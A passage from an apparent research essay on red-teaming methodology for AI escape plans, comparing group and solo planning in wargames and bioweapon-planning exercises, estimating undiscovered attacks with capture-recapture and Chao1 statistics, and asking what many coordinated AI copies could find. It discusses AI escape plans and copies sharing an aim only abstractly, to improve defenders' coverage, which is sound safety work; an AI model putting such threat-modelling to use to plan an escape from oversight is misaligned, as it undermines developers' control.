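Tang and colleagues also found that some puzzles that were hard for people were easy for agents, and vice versa. A mixed team could therefore solve more than people or agents alone, just as a web specialist and a cryptographer can solve more together. But adding a person to an agent helps only if the person contributes something the agent lacks. In their contest, though, people who worked with an AI assistant often held it back with vague or incomplete requests, and the best independent agents beat most of the human teams.

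### Is it the people or the discussion?

Most of a contest team's advantage probably comes from having a wider range of skills and working on many puzzles at once. The best picoCTF teams organised themselves around these two things, and some did so with people they had never worked with before. A red team could get both benefits by recruiting testers with different backgrounds and giving each a different part of the system to attack, and the testers wouldn't have to meet.

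Discussion seems to help most when a player is stuck. The team that worked on its reverse-engineering puzzles together may have found solutions none of its members would have reached alone. But nobody counted how many puzzles teams solved this way, or checked whether a night's sleep would have helped the stuck player just as much.

Discussion also has little chance to help in these contests, because the puzzles are separate and a discovery in one rarely helps with another. An escape plan, however, may combine two weaknesses, each of which a different specialist working alone would dismiss as harmless.

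Contest organisers guarantee that every puzzle has a solution and usually say which specialty it belongs to. A red team has to decide for itself where to look. If it divides the work by familiar specialties, nobody will be responsible for kinds of attack that fall outside them.

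## What do wargame cells add to the picture?

In a wargame, small teams called cells each play one side of a conflict and take turns making decisions. Unlike capture-the-flag players, they have to decide for themselves where to look for a way in.

A cell playing the adversary typically starts with an objective, a budget and other limits. Its members discuss strategies, settle on one and work out the details. The organisers then announce that something has gone wrong, or that the other side has responded, and the members revise their plan. Players call each round a move. Time is short, and the members have to agree on a single plan at every move.

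When a wargame cell adopts one member's plan, it gives up the others, so discussion can eliminate an unusual plan as well as improve it. In a brainstorming experiment, by contrast, someone can add an odd idea to the list without displacing anyone else's.

Suppose each of three testers has a 20% chance of settling on a particular unusual plan. If they work alone and each submit a plan, at least one will submit the unusual one 49% of the time. If they form a cell and adopt whatever the majority prefers, the cell will submit it only 10% of the time. If a single supporter can always persuade the other two, the chance returns to 49%, and the plan may be better because three people have worked on it. Persuasion is easiest when someone can prove that a plan works, which players can seldom do in a wargame.

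### Two cells with the same target

In July 2003, Sandia National Laboratories held a three-day game in which two cells played terrorists. *Red Gaming in Support of the War on Terrorism* (Moore, Whitley and Craft, 2004) reports that the cells had the same target, the same imaginary budget and two imaginary years to prepare, but had to plan different kinds of attack. In one cell, the leader had hand-picked the members and already knew them, mostly from intelligence work. The other cell consisted of specialists who had never met.

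The two cells worked in "radically different" ways. One was disciplined and centred on its leader, while the other was much more chaotic, with a leader who encouraged debate and then built a plan from the ideas that came up. The cell with more operational experience took more care to avoid detection, and the other did more of its research online. Because there were only two cells, and they differed in experience, leadership, task and how well their members knew each other, nobody can say which of these factors caused the contrast.

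Observers also saw dominant members control who got to speak. The organisers moved one player out of a cell so that the rest would participate more. Groups lose ideas when members have to take turns speaking, even when everyone is polite, and a domineering member presumably makes the loss worse.

The organisers wanted to record the options that the cells rejected as well as those they accepted. They gave note-takers forms for this, but the forms were of limited value and the work exhausted the note-takers. Moore and colleagues recommended a system that would show players their current plan alongside every alternative they had considered. A red team would benefit from such a record even more than Sandia, because defenders otherwise never learn about the plans the team rejected.

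Late in the game, the organisers announced events that upset the cells' plans. The cells' responses revealed weaknesses and produced other ways of carrying out particular steps. This is an advantage over a single brainstorming session, but it comes from playing several moves, and a person planning alone could respond to the same announcements.

The players said the game added something that analysis alone lacked, including a sense of urgency. Moore and colleagues also valued how members built on one another's ideas, though they thought the finer details might be better worked out away from the game. Neither opinion is strong evidence for working in groups, since people who brainstorm together tend to overrate how well it went.

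Afterwards, specialists in the culture of the real terrorist groups pointed out that both cells had set up a Western-style chain of command. They also thought that real terrorists might start with the people they trusted and choose a plan to suit those people's skills, instead of choosing a plan and then looking for the skills. So two cells can look very different and still share an assumption that the real adversary wouldn't make. Testers who play the role of an AI system face a similar risk if they all assume that it would plan as a person does.

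### How much do cells' plans vary?

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a larger exercise with the AI models of summer 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) examined whether those models made such an attack easier to plan. Their answer is out of date because the models have improved so much since. But the exercise also provides rare expert ratings of plans that several cells made for the same scenario.

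Twelve cells of three people worked on four scenarios, three cells to each. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two AI assistants. Each cell had seven weeks to produce one written plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task.

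Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their ratings and submitted final ones. Mouton and colleagues then calculated a viability score by multiplying the biological and operational ratings and taking the square root, which gives lopsided plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. One cell scored 4.5 on operations but only 1.25 on biology, so its viability score was 2.4 instead of 2.9.

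| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and assistant A | Internet and assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Cells with an assistant scored 0.22 points lower on average, which was far from statistically significant. With so few cells, a true difference of about a point in either direction would also fit the data.

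The gaps between cells working on the same scenario were much larger, with 1.2 to 1.9 points between the best and worst. Three extra cells with less balanced membership also worked on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.1 and 1.25. The other consisted of language-model experts with no background in biology or operations, and scored 5.2, the highest of all 15 cells.

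That last score is somewhat inflated. Only four experts rated the cell's plan, and the plan skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it at about 4.7, behind the best of the original twelve. Still, the cell did far better than its members' backgrounds would suggest, which Mouton and colleagues attributed mainly to careful reading, not expertise with language models. They concluded that who was in a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had an AI assistant.

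The ratings also give a rough idea of what an organiser gains by running several cells. The 12 plans in the table average 3.4, while the highest-rated plan for each scenario averages 4.0. Some of that gain comes from chance variation in the ratings. But no type of cell was reliably the best (internet-only cells came first in two scenarios and cells with assistant A in the other two), so an organiser who could run only one cell per scenario would have had to guess which type to use.

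Mouton and colleagues reasonably treated the variation between cells as a nuisance, because it obscured the effect they were trying to measure. A red team that wants wide coverage might welcome it. But the scores measure the plans' quality, not how much they differed, so three cells could have had the same idea and developed it with varying skill. Nobody planned alone, so the exercise also can't show whether the three members of a cell would have produced a better plan between them by working separately.

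### Does discussion correct a mistake that everyone shares?

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large group experiments to test the common hope that groups catch foreign policy errors their members would make alone. They studied biases that make people more willing to choose conflict, such as taking bigger risks when facing a loss and thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it (reactive devaluation).

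Carly Wayne, one of Kertzer's co-authors, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Kertzer adds that deliberation is unlikely to reduce risk-taking after a setback.

This is to be expected if all the members lean the same way, because then nobody has a reason to object. In the letters-to-numbers puzzle, a member could prove a colleague's deduction wrong, but nobody on a red team can do the same for a shared assumption that a misbehaving AI system would act quickly. The team might spend all day improving fast plans and never consider one that involves waiting for months.

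Changing a group's members may affect its decisions more than giving the same members longer to talk. Kertzer (2022) argued in a talk that advisers' own attitudes to the use of force shape what a state does, even though the leader makes the decision. The argument is based on records of 2,881 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. But presidents may choose advisers who already agree with them, so it is hard to separate the advisers' influence from the president's own preferences.

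In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams for a crisis game. The teams advised the US president during an imaginary confrontation with China, choosing from a menu of 21 actions over two moves. The game therefore measured how teams choose between plans, not whether they can invent new ones.

Every team started the second move from the same accident, whatever it had recommended in the first. Yet teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so again, compared with 65% for teams that had tried to calm things down. A cell that leans one way at the start will probably keep leaning that way, so an organiser who also wants to see the opposite approach may need a second cell. No expert played alone, so we can't tell from the game whether discussion made the teams more or less aggressive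 than their members would have been alone.

Lamparth and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the game by writing out a discussion among six imaginary experts. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. The imaginary experts rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing them all as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the models' choices.

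In another test, the models chose more actions overall when they wrote a discussion first than when they chose directly, and they were less likely to choose passive actions, such as holding fire. One model wrote every part, so the discussion changed the choices without adding any knowledge that the model lacked. A similar test with people would show how much of a cell's behaviour comes from the meeting format and how much from what members learn from each other.

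### Can outsiders widen the search?

In 2004, the new US Department of Homeland Security was running a programme called the Analytic Red Cell, which invited outsiders to imagine how terrorists might strike next. The programme was already under way that July, when the 9/11 Commission accused the American government of a "failure of imagination". *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog post summarising a 2004 Washington Post story, says that about 20 people would meet for a day and split into smaller groups. Participants included futurists, philosophers, programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer. Intelligence analysts then compared the groups' reports with what they knew about actual threats.

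The thriller writer, Brad Meltzer, says in *Heroes For A Day* that the department already had hundreds of people "thinking the same thoughts about the same targets". So it was trying to fix convergence by changing who took part.

The New Republic's *Novel Approach* describes one of these sessions. Meltzer, a novelist, sat with a chemist, a psychologist, a Secret Service officer and some intelligence staff, and proposed the craziest attack he could think of. The chemist and the officer then told him what wouldn't work and what would. Having specialists check a novelist's varied ideas for feasibility seems sensible, but their corrections can also turn an unusual plan into a familiar one. In this session, the officer improved the plan by steering it towards a security flaw they already knew about.

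Participants seem to have enjoyed the programme. Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016) quotes another thriller writer, Brad Thor, who called it "aggressive, forward-thinking". The New Republic also interviewed critics. Marc Sageman, who had written a well-regarded book on terrorist networks, turned down invitations to such exercises because he thought the people involved had overactive imaginations. Steve Simon, a former White House security official, compared the exercises to inkblot tests, in which people project their own fears onto a shape. According to the magazine, some officials had imagined an attack like the one in September 2001 before it happened, so a shortage of ideas may not have been the main problem.

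No evaluation of the programme's results appears to be public. A useful one would report how many of the ideas were new to the analysts, and whether groups in the same session gave different answers to the same question. Without that evidence, the programme shows only that an organisation worried about its uniformity can recruit outsiders to work on its problem for a day.

Even an organisation that wants outsiders may screen out the most unusual ones. ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008) describes SIGMA, a group of science fiction writers who advised Homeland Security and other agencies. Its founder at first recruited only authors with doctorates, so that officials would take them seriously. The group later dropped the rule and grew to 35 members.

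### Experiments on inventing harm

Participants in brainstorming experiments usually have to think of helpful ideas, while an adversary cell has to think of harmful ones. Psychologists call inventing original ways to hurt people "malevolent creativity". Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025), in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, counted 182 papers on the wider subject of "dark creativity", which also covers ideas that cause harm through carelessness.

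In a common test, people read about a provocation, such as a neighbour who refuses to pay them for helping to renovate a flat, and list original ways to take revenge. Researchers count the ideas and rate how harmful and original they are. Perchtold‐Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2020), in *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, gave a test of this kind to 105 students. Students tended to do better on it if they did well on ordinary creativity tests, were more antagonistic by temperament, or were angrier when they arrived.

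The participants worked individually. So did the 155 working adults in *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity* (Linnell and Reiter-Palmon, 2026), who were asked to describe an unfair situation at work in several ways before thinking of responses. Rietzschel, who co-wrote the 2025 review, also studies group brainstorming, but experiments comparing groups with individuals on harmful ideas are hard to find, if any exist.

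The link with ordinary creativity is some reason to expect that talking would reduce the number of harmful ideas, just as it reduces the number of helpful ones. The reduction might be larger for harmful ideas, since people may hesitate to describe a cruel idea in front of colleagues. But a group that treats the exercise as a game might encourage its members to go further than they would alone. This would be easy to test, because the revenge test already exists and takes little time. We would learn less about escape plans, which don't require anger and may involve many more steps than getting back at a neighbour.

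### What would a fair comparison take?

Nobody planned alone in the RAND, Sandia and crisis-game exercises, so a sceptic can fairly object that they show nothing about the effect of working in a group. People who value wargames can reply that a fifteen-minute task will never produce a plan developed over weeks or revised after repeated setbacks.

The reply is right, and it is a good reason to run wargames. If a cell thinks of a workable plan that the defender missed, the defender has to deal with it, even if someone working alone would have thought of it too. But the reply isn't a reason to prefer cells to individuals, because an organiser could give a solo planner the same seven weeks and setbacks.

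RAND's ratings make it possible to estimate how large a proper test would need to be. The test would randomly assign people to cells of three or to nominal groups of three, whose members each write their own plan. If scores varied as much as they did among RAND's cells within a scenario, detecting a one-point difference would take about nine cells and nine nominal groups, or 54 people (at 80% power and 5% significance). Detecting a half-point difference would take about 200 people and up to 16,000 hours of work.

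Each nominal group would hand in three plans, and taking the highest of the three ratings would reward luck. A separate panel could instead choose one of the three before scoring begins. To compare variety as well as quality, judges would also need to sort all the plans into attack families, including those the cells considered and rejected.

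## How many attacks did nobody find?

A red team can report the attacks it found, but the developer also needs some idea of how many it missed. If several people search separately, the overlap between their lists can help estimate that number. Two testers with nearly the same list have probably found most of what people like them can find, but if their lists have little in common, many more attacks probably remain.

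Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and check how many have marks. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, mention that the mathematician Laplace reportedly used a version of this method to estimate the population of France in 1802.

### Estimating from two lists

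Suppose one team finds a attack families, another finds b, and m families appear on both lists. The estimated total, N, is

N = (a × b) / m

Suppose the first team finds 30 families and the second finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team then found 40% of the first team's families. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 24 families are 40% of the total, so there are 60. The two lists contain 42 different families (30 + 24 - 12), which would leave 18 that nobody found.

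With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If there are 60 families, an overlap of 10 or 15 would be unsurprising, but the formula would estimate 28 unfound families with an overlap of 10 and only 9 with an overlap of 15.

Now suppose the teams had traded ideas and ended up with 20 families in common. The formula would give 36 families in all. The two lists would contain 34, so only two would seem to be missing. The developer would conclude that the search was almost finished, even though the teams had found eight fewer families than before.

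Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If the teams took different parts of the system and had only four families in common, the formula would give 180. The capture-the-flag teams had good reasons to split their puzzles this way, but a red team that does so can't use the overlap in its findings to estimate what it missed.

An interacting group has a more basic problem, because it produces only one list and there is nothing to compare it with. Working apart therefore gives the developer evidence about the attacks nobody found, an advantage that brainstorming experiments don't measure. A group could keep some of this evidence if its members wrote private lists before they met.

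### What rare finds say about missing ones

When there are more than two searchers, counting the attack families that only one person found and those that two people found helps estimate how many nobody found. The searchers probably missed some families if many had only one finder, and probably missed few if each had several.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this into a number. If S is the number of families seen, f1 the number seen once and f2 the number seen twice, the total is at least about

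S + f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose testers find 50 families, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The formula adds 400 / 20 = 20 unseen families, so there are at least 70. This is a lower bound because any number of other families could be so hard to find that testers would rarely see them even once.

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next find will be new. It divides the number of families seen once by the total number of finds. If the 50 families came from 120 reports, the chance that the next report describes a new family is 20 / 120, or one in six. That is lower than the share of families still missing (at least 20 of 70, or 29%), because the missing families tend to be harder to find.

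*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both estimates to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of semi-random inputs into software to see whether any make it crash. It treated each path through the software as a species and each input as a captured animal. In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used library for reading images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
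| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated wait for the next one | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

Someone deciding whether to stop based on the time since the last discovery would have been wrong both times. At 12 hours, the search seemed to be over, though new paths were still appearing every couple of minutes on average. At 24 hours, it still seemed productive, though it had nearly finished. A red-team manager could make the same mistake by stopping after an unproductive afternoon or continuing because someone had a good idea that morning.

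The estimates of the total were less impressive. The figures at 12 hours imply about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours about 5,200. The 24-hour estimate was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. At 24 hours it had found roughly 5,100, which was estimated to be 97.9% of the total but was less than 95% of what it had found by the end of the week.

One possible reason is that the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that worked, so its attempts are not independent. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with more than eight months of fuzzing in total, and found that they still performed reasonably well.

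These estimates can't account for a breakthrough, however. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements (its individual instructions). Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% in another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Human attackers have breakthroughs too. A HackAPrompt team discovered a new type of attack, and an estimate made the day before would not have included what followed.

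The fuzzer never crashed the library. Böhme argues that, in such a case, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose a flaw. That limit helps a tester decide whether to continue, but it's less reassuring about an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. An attack that a fuzzer would hit once in a billion tries may be obvious to someone who has read the code.

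### How often do separate people have the same idea?

Kornish and Ulrich studied repetition in five sets of ideas for products, services and new businesses, 1,368 ideas in all. The ideas came from students, about half of them mid-career professionals, who worked separately and usually contributed five each. Raters then looked for identical or nearly identical ideas.

Between 87% and 96% of the ideas in each set were distinct, where two ideas counted as the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw the pair called them identical. In one set, 58 students had 290 ideas for products that other students might buy, and 271 were distinct. Kornish and Ulrich estimated that an unlimited number of similar students would produce 2,115 distinct ideas, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333. By that estimate, the 58 students had found only about an eighth of them.

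If a red team's list of attacks has almost no duplicates, most of the attacks probably haven't been found yet, even though a manager might be pleased that nobody seems to have wasted any time.

The estimate depends heavily on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same. If agreement from half the raters had been enough to count two product ideas as the same, there would have been 252 different ideas instead of 271, and the formula would have given a total of about 1,000 instead of 2,115. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped the ideas more broadly, by the need they met and by general category. The estimates below allow for some ideas being more popular than others, so the first total is a little higher than 2,115.

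| What counts as one idea | Found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical products | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| Products that meet the same specific need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| Products in the same general category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

So the same 290 ideas covered either 12% or 85% of the possibilities, depending on how the possibilities are counted. A red team's coverage is just as ambiguous unless the team defines an attack family. The sensible definition depends on the defence. The developer should count categories if one fix stops every attack in a category, and variants if each variant needs its own fix.

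Small disagreements about how to sort attacks into families can also change the result. In the example with 50 families, suppose a reviewer decides that ten of the 20 families seen once are really five families seen twice. There are now 45 families, ten seen once and 15 seen twice. The Chao1 estimate of the total falls from 70 to 48, and the estimated number of missing families falls from 20 to three.

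An estimate of what other people might find should count the people who found each attack rather than the submissions. One attack in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 63 versions but seems to have come from only one person, so counting submissions would make it look common.

Kornish and Ulrich found no sign that unusual ideas, the kind most likely to be missed, were better than common ones. In half of their ten tests, ideas that resembled more of the others got significantly higher ratings, and in none did they get significantly lower ones. But the ratings measured appeal, and a product that many people think of may be one that many people want. The finding may not apply to attacks, because an attack doesn't work better when more testers think of it, and a developer has probably already blocked the common ones.

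### Overlap among bug hunters

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. These outsiders mostly work separately on real systems, so the overlap among their findings should be more relevant to red teaming than the overlap among students' product ideas.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. In programmes with twice as many hunters, about 2.1 times as many bugs were typically found. Each hunter tended to find a limited number in any one programme and then run out. Maillart and colleagues concluded that each person brings a different combination of skills and ways of thinking, and that companies should focus on recruiting newcomers instead of keeping hunters who have already done well.

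That is encouraging for pooling many separate testers, but it compares different programmes. A large company with a lot of buggy software may attract more hunters because there are more bugs to find. If the same company doubled its number of hunters, they would probably find more of the same bugs as each other, and fewer than twice as many in total. The data also cover only rewarded reports, so we can't tell from them how often two hunters found the same bug.

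Discoveries also fell off after a programme's launch, but this doesn't necessarily mean that few bugs remained, because hunters also leave for newer programmes. Each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

Researchers have looked for direct evidence of overlap by studying how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which they call rediscovery. The rate is controversial because governments sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to tell the software's developer about a flaw.

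Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four pieces of software and found that 12.7% were independently reported more than once. The rate was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. RAND studied a small private collection of flaws and found a lower rate, which Herr and Ablon (2017) give as 5.7% a year in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. CyberScoop reports that the RAND figure reached 40% after 14 years.

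Some of the disagreement comes from what people count. In the original version of their paper, Herr and colleagues put Chrome's rate at 12.57% within 60 days alone. They later found that many of the "duplicates" came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice. Removing these lowered the rate to 10.8% over the whole period. A red team estimating what it missed would also have to remove repeat reports from the same member.

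Other errors make the rate too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public, so Herr and colleagues could see rediscoveries only between the first report and the fix. Records are also incomplete. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the OpenSSL project credited only one in its records.

These rates can't be used in the two-team formula, which requires two complete lists from searches of known length. Bug reports don't provide such lists. Other people rediscovered only 10.8% of Chrome's known flaws, perhaps because they ran out of time before the fix came out. The low rate therefore doesn't show that they had found only 10.8% of all its flaws, or that a huge number remained.

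Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, gave Herr and colleagues its duplicate rates by severity. The rate was 16.9% for the most serious flaws, 28.1% for the next tier and 25.8% for the one after that. These figures are from 2017 or earlier, before AI changed how people look for bugs. If the pattern still holds, an estimate based on flaws of all severities would overstate how complete the search for serious ones is.

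### Easy attacks and similar searchers

The two-team formula assumes that every attack is equally easy to find, which is never true, so it can undercount even when the teams don't communicate. Suppose there are 200 attack families, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. On average, each team finds 90 families, and 65 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 125. The two lists together contain 115 families, so only about ten seem to be missing, but the real number is 85, nearly all of them hard to find.

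RAND's figures are consistent with some flaws being much harder to find than others. If the chance of rediscovery had stayed at 5.7% a year, other people would have found 56% of the flaws after 14 years, but they found only 40%. They may have found the easy flaws early, leaving mostly hard ones, although the collection is too small to establish this.

Kornish and Ulrich tried to correct for some ideas being more popular than others, which raised their totals by 4% to 10%. The correction is probably too small because they inferred how popularity varies from the ideas people submitted, which leave out the least popular ones.

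Testers with the same training and reading cause a similar error. Their lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimated total is too low.

Shared tools can have this effect even when the people using them have no contact. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau as saying that security reports about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had risen in about two years from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Tarreau added that two people now reported the same bug every day, which had "never happened before". The kernel's *Security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.

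In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of the duplicate reports. People who report to that list can't see each other's reports, so they can't be copying them there. They find the same bugs because they run similar tools on the same code. If two of them each reported 50 bugs and had 45 in common, the formula would estimate a total of 56 bugs, of which they had found 55. We could safely conclude only that the tools had found most of the bugs they were able to find.

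A developer can check an estimate by adding a third team with a different background. In the example with 200 families, the first two teams' lists implied a total of 125, of which only ten, or 8%, were missing. If that were right, about 8% of the third team's finds would be new. If 40% are new, the estimate was far too low. A low figure is weaker evidence that the estimate was right, since the third team may have missed the same families as the others.

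### Attacks that none of the searchers could find

No adjustment to the formulas can account for attacks that nobody in the sample could devise. Kornish and Ulrich give the example of asking schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons for surgical instrument ideas. Each group would produce a different set, and you could use the children's ideas to estimate how many more ideas children might have, but not to learn what surgeons would think of. Böhme applies the same condition to fuzzing, where every estimate covers only the inputs that the particular fuzzer can generate.

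The Linux kernel may be a recent example. For several years, each release fixed an average of about 500 catalogued flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number has risen to nearly 2,000 as AI systems have joined the search. Some of the increase must come from the extra effort, and people might eventually have found many of the same flaws. But if AI tools can find some flaws that human reviewers almost never notice, the overlap among the reviewers' findings could not have revealed how many of those flaws there were.

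Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who use the same models will have the same blind spots, though Sprague runs HackerOne and has a commercial interest in human hunters.

Escape plans are usually collected from a few dozen people with similar careers, but the adversary is an AI system. Heavy overlap among the testers' plans can show that people like them are running out of new ones. But a plan that would never occur to any of them adds nothing to f1 or f2, so the estimate stays the same however many such plans exist.

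## What could many coordinated AI copies find that human groups would not?

A developer can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once. The copies all have the same training, so they differ only in what each has read since and in the random choices a model makes as it writes. This section is about a large set of copies, perhaps of several models, that pursue one aim and read each other's notes. Whether AI copies would really adopt a common aim is a separate question, but the discussion below assumes they do.

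Copies that work separately resemble a nominal group, with the drawback that all its members had exactly the same education. If the copies exchange notes, they resemble an interacting group with the same drawback.

### Which human losses would carry over?

Copies can all write to a shared file at the same time, so they shouldn't lose ideas while waiting for a turn. They also have no careers to protect, so they have no obvious reason to withhold odd ideas. But training could have a similar effect to career concerns if it makes a model leave certain kinds of idea out of its answers.

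Human groups tend to discuss what all their members already know. AI copies could avoid this by searching a complete record of what the others have found. But models often become less reliable as they have more to read, so a large set of copies will probably share summaries instead, which can omit important details.

Convergence is the loss most likely to carry over to AI copies. In the crisis game described earlier, the imaginary experts that a single model wrote rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites research in which debating models that made the same errors ended up agreeing on them.

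### How similar are the copies' ideas?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The researchers scored how similar two answers were, with 1 as the maximum, using software that turns the meaning of a text into numbers. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, so mixing several models may add less variety than one would hope.

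Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will score high even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Pairs with clearly different ideas typically scored about 0.7, the bottom of the range for different models. Still, the original study's answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the effect.

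Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. About 81% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But the answers contained 37 different comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Of these, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

A model can therefore produce one idea far more often than any other and still produce many rarer ones. An idea that appears in one answer out of 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 runs. Repetition means that a search needs more runs, which additional copies can provide, but no number of copies will find an idea that the model never produces.

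Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies to learn whether people vary more than models. In one test, they listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork. The average person and the average model scored about the same for originality, but people's answers differed much more from each other. The average distance between answers was 0.74 for people and 0.46 for models, where 0 means identical answers.

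Part of that gap came from phrasing. The gap halved when Wenger and Kenett looked only at one-word answers, where the distances were 0.85 for people and 0.71 for models. They also found that five models from the same family were almost as varied as a set from different companies (0.441 against 0.445). Duke University quotes Wenger's explanation that commercial models all learn from the same data, "the entirety of the internet", and have the same goal.

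Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones seem, if anything, more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of unusual uses with 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On more varied requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to 0.32. Some of the decline may reflect longer answers, which Patel and colleagues did not control for. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, a version of the instructions that led to longer answers also made the models look more alike.

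### Do models fail on the same problems?

Two models can word their answers alike and still have different weaknesses. For a red team, it matters more whether one model solves problems that another can't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

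They then simulated a job market to see how this affects a large pool. Twenty firms each used a model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, an applicant would have had only a 0.3% chance of rejection by all 20, but about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been rightly rejected as unsuitable, but applicants clearly had far fewer than 20 separate chances.

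Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all 67 models in a pool, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same problem. On a mathematics test, they all missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The shared failure rate was 7.9% on programming problems and 12.7% on science questions that required a written answer. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems, because none of the answers was right.

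Chen also shows that comparing models two at a time can understate how often all of them fail together. Judging from the overlaps between pairs, all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the true figure. Estimates of what a red team missed have the same weakness when they rely on the overlap between two lists.

The pool still produced more correct answers than any single model. On a harder set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 85%, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97%. An attacker that could test every answer would reach that 97%, but without a test it would have to guess which model was right. Chen built software to make that choice on an easier set of questions, and it achieved almost none of the possible gain. Human groups have the same trouble when they can't prove which idea is right.

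These ceilings apply only to choosing among finished answers. Copies that combined one model's partial solution with another's could exceed them, just as people can when they combine partial plans.

### Can instructions make copies differ?

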